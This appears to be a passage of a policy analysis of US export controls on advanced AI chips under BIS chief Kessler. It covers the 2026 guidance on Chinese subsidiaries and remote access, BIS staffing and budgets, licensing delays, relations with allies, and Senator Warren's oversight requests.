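The guidance of 31 May 2026 requires a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It came as a surprise, according to Reuters' *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*. It was meant to close a potential loophole that may have led companies to export Nvidia's most sophisticated Blackwell processors to these subsidiaries.

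Warren and Andy Kim criticized the administration the next day. Warren argued that its "failure to update export control regulations" for a year and a half might have let America's most advanced chips reach Chinese companies, and she wanted Lutnick to testify. She had earlier asked Kessler, in question 22, to update the chip controls every year. The Bureau had changed them in January, but to allow H200 sales.

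The guidance left open what would happen to chips already delivered. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed Kessler on this because the guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or other loopholes.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data center abroad. Controls on shipments do not stop this, because the chips never enter China and the company never takes possession of them.

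The problem became hard to ignore in November 2026 with the affair over Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company linked to Nvidia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Bloomberg also connected the Bureau's response to scrutiny after "an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia", according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

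The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Those that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat.

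The rule is a control but not a ban, because the Bureau will decide each application case by case. It deals with chips in data centers overseas, so it leaves out the example in Warren's question 25, in which a Chinese company logs in to a computer in the United States to use design software.

The same rule finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It replaced the worldwide license requirement with the earlier requirements for certain groups of countries, Morrison Foerster noted, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This is much simpler for most buyers than the Biden system of tiers and caps, which fits Kessler's promise of something less burdensome. It is less certain that the new system is more effective, because if smugglers move to a country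 the rule doesn't cover, the government will have to notice and add it, much as it has to keep adding front companies to the Entity List.

Warren and Rounds did not get the requirement they sought to keep computing power in the United States. The main changes listed in the Bureau's summary of the rule do not restore the 50 percent condition, and companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five added countries without a license if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

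### Kessler's "No" and who made the decisions

The H200 decision is compatible with Kessler's "No". Trump said he had informed Xi of it and Xi had responded positively, which suggests the offer came from Washington. China's reluctance to let the chips in also makes it unlikely that Xi demanded them.

The H20 decision is harder to reconcile with his answer. Bessent and Lutnick have both said the administration eased a control on semiconductors as part of a bargain with Beijing. There is no public evidence that Xi asked for that chip by name, so the answer may still hold if read literally. But Warren had warned in her letter against weakening controls for short-term deals, and this was such a deal. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule after Trump and Xi met in Busan is similar.

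Kessler did not make these bargains. Trump announced the H200 sales himself, and cabinet members negotiated with China. Kessler's Bureau carried out the policy by writing the H200 regulation and issuing the licenses, and he signed the notice extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. His answer to question 9 said only what he would consider, and he could not bind the President. It is not known whether he argued against any of these decisions in private.

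Kessler has a clearer share of responsibility for the delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, since the Bureau's job is to draft export regulations. But the eventual rule, the measure closest to what he had promised in answers 20 and 25, was apparently written by others. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and the release came in the same month that Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. The Commerce Department evidently had some part in the work, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the department as completing it.

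## Running the Bureau: staff, allies, industry and Congress

### Why staff numbers mattered

Export controls take a lot of labor. An official has to read each license application and judge whether to trust the buyer. After the goods are shipped, another official may have to visit the buyer to check that they are where they should be.

License review follows a fixed timetable, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The Bureau has nine days for an initial review and may then send the application to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency panel and, if necessary, to a second one. The Bureau must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, although the count pauses in a few circumstances, such as while an applicant answers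 questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these visits, called end-use checks, in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods had shipped. Officers posted at US embassies and consulates did 88 percent of the checks.

When Kessler appeared before the committee, the Bureau had a budget of $191 million and 585 funded positions for all its work. Fifty-two of those positions were vacant at the end of September 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The licensing side had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, but the applications it processed each year had risen 53 percent, to almost 38,000 in 2023.

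The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows that the Bureau had just 12 officers overseas, in ten cities. If all 12 worked throughout fiscal 2025, they averaged about 135 checks each. Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia, the region through which smugglers allegedly sent chips in several later cases. Matthew Axelrod, the Bureau's enforcement chief under Biden, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024) that it sometimes flew agents out from the United States to fill the gaps.

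### The licensing slowdown

The delays that exporters complained about in early 2025 had another cause, a pause on new license applications. The Bureau imposed it in February during the administration's policy review, then lifted and reimposed it several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*. In June the Bureau's Tim Mooney told an industry advisory committee that licenses were moving but some were taking longer. One member replied that they had not seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt".

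The Bureau's own averages are less dramatic. It reported a mean processing time of 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, which included a 43-day government shutdown. Warren later compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and blamed Kessler and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Nearly all of that increase had happened by the end of 2024, under Biden, according to the Bureau's figures.

However, the averages cover only applications that the Bureau has finished processing, so an application that has been pending for a year does not raise them until the Bureau decides it. The Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Chip companies also reported longer waits. Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*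 (2026).

### What Kessler told senators about staff

Kessler said at the hearing that he aimed to ensure the Bureau had enough people to enforce trade rules around the world, according to a paraphrase by the law firm Buchanan. The firm did not report a staffing figure or any comment on cuts.

Warren asked three written questions on the subject, and the Senate Banking Committee published his replies. In Question 14, she asked whether he would report to the committee within 180 days on the tools and resources the Bureau needed to catch violators. He said he would "welcome the opportunity to consult" but did not mention the deadline. In Question 16, she asked whether the Bureau needed more enforcement officials overseas. He promised to review the number and, if it was inadequate, to work with Congress on a solution.

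Question 24 covered whether the Bureau needed more resources, whether it needed more experts in emerging technology, and whether potential staff cuts concerned Kessler. He said he would review whether the workforce was adequate, including its technical expertise, but did not respond to the part about cuts. A nominee has reasons not to criticize the White House that chose him, but the question was timely because the administration was already pushing senior career officials out of the Bureau.

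He was more open with his own staff. On 27 March 2025, two weeks after his confirmation, he told them in a closed-door meeting that the Bureau might have to prepare for staffing changes, and he mentioned the Department of Government Efficiency, the office behind the administration's mass layoffs. He also said there was "a place for growing", because the Bureau's size was "not commensurate with the importance of the issues" it handled. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* describes a recording of both remarks. In them he answered most of question 24, a month late.

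The White House budget office had just announced it would block about $20 million of the Bureau's funding, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). Axelrod, by then in private practice, saw a tension between the administration's wish for aggressive enforcement and its focus on costs. "Fewer agents and analysts generally means fewer enforcement activities," he said in Export Compliance Manager's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025).

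### The budget requests

In May 2025 the administration changed course and asked Congress for $303 million for fiscal 2026, which would be the largest increase in the Bureau's history. Axios reported that Kessler defended the request before a House subcommittee in June. His testimony came well within the 180 days Warren had wanted for a report, although she had wanted that report to go to the Senate Banking Committee.

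| | Total budget | Enforcement positions | Officers overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $191 million | 247 | 12 |
| Requested for fiscal 2026 | $303 million | 473 | 30 |
| Fiscal 2026 | $235 million | 299 | 25 |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $450 million | 669 | 65 |

The Bureau asked for 193 more special agents in its fiscal 2026 request. It argued that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each (26 elsewhere in the same document), while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10. It also called 12 overseas officers "far too few", which resolved a question that Kessler had promised in answer 16 to review.

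The request also included $6 million for 19 technical experts, such as engineers and chemists. They would mainly support the new agents by determining which items needed a license and testifying in court. Warren had asked about experts for a different job, following new developments in AI and semiconductors. The Bureau had 33 technical staff supporting about 150 investigators and wanted to keep roughly that ratio. With all the new hires, the ratio would have gone from one expert for every five investigators to one for every six or seven.

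The House Appropriations Committee proposed giving BIS the full $303 million the administration had requested (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). Its Senate counterpart approved $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final bill provided $235 million, which gave BIS about two-fifths of the increase the administration had sought (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*). Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

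The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement increase he was defending would cost nearly $152 million a year, less than half the penalties the Bureau imposed in 2025. But those penalties came largely from a few big cases that may not recur.

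In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He wanted $301 million for that unit alone, more than the whole Bureau's current budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* sets a total $670 million lower than the year before. If Congress keeps to that total, the money would have to come from other programs.

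The number of overseas officers roughly doubled in Kessler's first sixteen months, so he kept his word on them better than on most things he promised to review. The case for the larger requests is weaker than it could be, because GAO found that the Bureau could not document the analysis behind its annual requests for positions and had last done a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed to write a long-term plan.

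More staff would not necessarily speed up licensing either. In a letter dated 29 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren cited reports that Kessler himself was holding up applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents. She also wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many people had left the Bureau. In November, former Commerce officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

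Kessler's defense is that the previous administration approved licenses too easily. The Bureau reported issuing more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List under Biden, but only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China also added work that deserved close attention. This may justify slow decisions on risky buyers, but it does not explain why decisions on chips for Canada should take 76 days.

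### Allies

Export controls work poorly if a foreign competitor can sell the same item. Warren raised this problem, known as "backfilling", in question 6 and noted that firms in allied countries had increased their sales to companies the United States had restricted.

In his prepared testimony, Kessler called diplomacy and international cooperation "an important element of effective export controls" and said it was critical to engage with allies. He qualified this in his written answers to senators. In question 4, Warren pointed out that ECRA favors controls that several countries adopt together, and asked when the United States should act alone. Kessler replied that it sometimes should, for instance when no foreign supplier has the item or when American controls would spur other countries to follow. In answer 6, he agreed with Lutnick that tariffs have a role in pressing other countries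 to stop sales to China. He wrote that diplomacy would be "a first step" and that tariffs and other pressure would be considered according to the interests at stake.

A month after the hearing, Kessler told staff at the March meeting that there could be no more "structured dialogue". He said the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which the Biden administration had used to coordinate export controls with Europe, was "like a curse word". He estimated that the United States led China in technology by 18 to 36 months and did not want to spend 12 of those months in such talks. He said the United States would decide which controls it wanted from its allies, "and then we're going to go and get it".

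These remarks are consistent with answer 6, in which he had already accepted pressure as a tool, but they fit much less well with the tone of his testimony. He had a reasonable complaint about one forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, because Russia is a member and can veto proposals. But Thibault Denamiel of CSIS told Export Compliance Manager that smaller groups of like-minded countries could avoid this problem, and that abandoning such groups would make it harder for Washington to get other countries to adopt its controls.

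The Bureau later reported some success with the new approach. Working with US trade negotiators, it got several countries to promise, in wider trade agreements, to align their export controls with American ones. It admitted that gaps remained, particularly on chipmaking equipment. The equipment gap is serious because Kessler had told Warren in answer 19 how important those controls were, and the Biden administration had spent years coordinating chip controls with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment.

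### Contact with industry

Warren also asked about reports that companies had too much influence over the Bureau. Kessler promised in answer 26 to listen to all sides and decide objectively. In answer 27 he said "Yes" when asked whether he would treat lobbyists the same whether or not they had given money to Trump's campaign or his family's interests. In answer 28 he declined to rule out taking pay from regulated companies for four years after leaving office, saying only that he would obey the ethics laws.

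At the March meeting, Kessler strictly limited his staff's contact with companies. They could discuss pending license applications, but other contact should be "very cabined-in". This reduces the chance that officials will leak market-moving decisions, but it also makes compliance harder, because exporters rely on such conversations to understand the rules. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described the department as engaging less with industry. However, the Bureau kept its help lines open and answered about 35,500 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, more than the year before.

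The limit does not address influence on Kessler's superiors. In her letter of 29 July 2026, Warren noted that the Bureau had given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, license-free access to advanced chips after Emirati officials and entities invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. She did not show that the investments had affected the Bureau's decision.

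### How much Kessler promised in writing

Kessler's first 25 written answers cover export controls, enforcement and chips. The table sorts them by what he promised to do. Each numbered question counts once, even if it had several parts, and its answer is classified by the firmest promise in any part. The exception is an answer in which he expressly declined to prejudge a case, which is listed in the row for such refusals even if he also offered a review.

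| Type of answer | Question numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clear commitment to do, or not do, something | 9, 12, 13 | 3 |
| Promise to review, consider or consult | 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21, 24, 25 | 13 |
| Refusal to prejudge | 18, 23 | 2 |
| Opinion or general principle only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 22 | 7 |

Some of these answers are hard to classify. In answer 10, on Russia, he wrote that he would "impose and enforce" controls, but only in line with national security and foreign policy, which ECRA requires anyway. In answer 22, he said the Bureau should update chip controls regularly. Counting both as commitments would raise that total to five out of 25.

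The tally supports the Democrats' complaint that his answers were thin, but it does not reliably predict what he did next. He promised only to review the number of overseas officers, then sought many more. The H20 deal went ahead despite his flat "No" to easing chip controls for Xi.

### What Congress can demand

Warren's strongest tool for following up was a provision of ECRA that requires the Commerce Department to give Congress any information it has obtained under the export regulations if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks. She could therefore demand license files without Republican support.

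In question 12 she asked Kessler to promise "timely and comprehensive" responses to such requests. He replied that he would comply with the provision, as the law already required, but did not use the words "timely" or "comprehensive". He also qualified his answers to two broader questions. In answer 39 he agreed to testify and provide necessary information in response to "valid requests" from the committee, "subject to practical constraints". Warren had also asked him to make the Bureau's other political appointees available, but he made a commitment only for himself. In answer 40 he agreed to comply with her information requests fully and on time, again subject to practical constraints.

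Congress also amended ECRA to require annual reports on end-use checks and on certain license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). But the Bureau does not always report on time. In July 2026, Warren was still asking for its 2024 annual report.

She had already joined a request under ECRA in March 2026, about exports of semi-automatic weapons, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Her formal demand on AI chips, dated 17 July and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), concerned the gap in the foundry rule. She asked for six sets of records by 7 August:

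- the Bureau's written advice to companies on selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms
- its advice to foundries and chip packagers on whether they needed licenses
- license applications and decisions under the foundry rule
- any advice on whether the rule's license requirements still applied
- the foundries' quarterly reports and customer vetting forms
- drafts of the Bureau's June guidance and any internal assessments of the gap

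The license applications, quarterly reports and vetting forms most clearly fit the law's wording, because companies submitted them to the Bureau. The department might argue that its own advice, drafts and assessments are not information it "obtained". Those internal records are also the most likely to show whether officials knew about the gap and chose to leave it open.

On 29 July Warren sent her second letter, asking about staff departures, licensing times and attendance at international meetings, and set a deadline of 12 August. Moolenaar, of the House Select Committee on China, asked for a staff briefing on the foundry rule by the end of that month. No reply to Warren's letters is publicly known. The Bureau may have answered in private, since license files contain commercial secrets.
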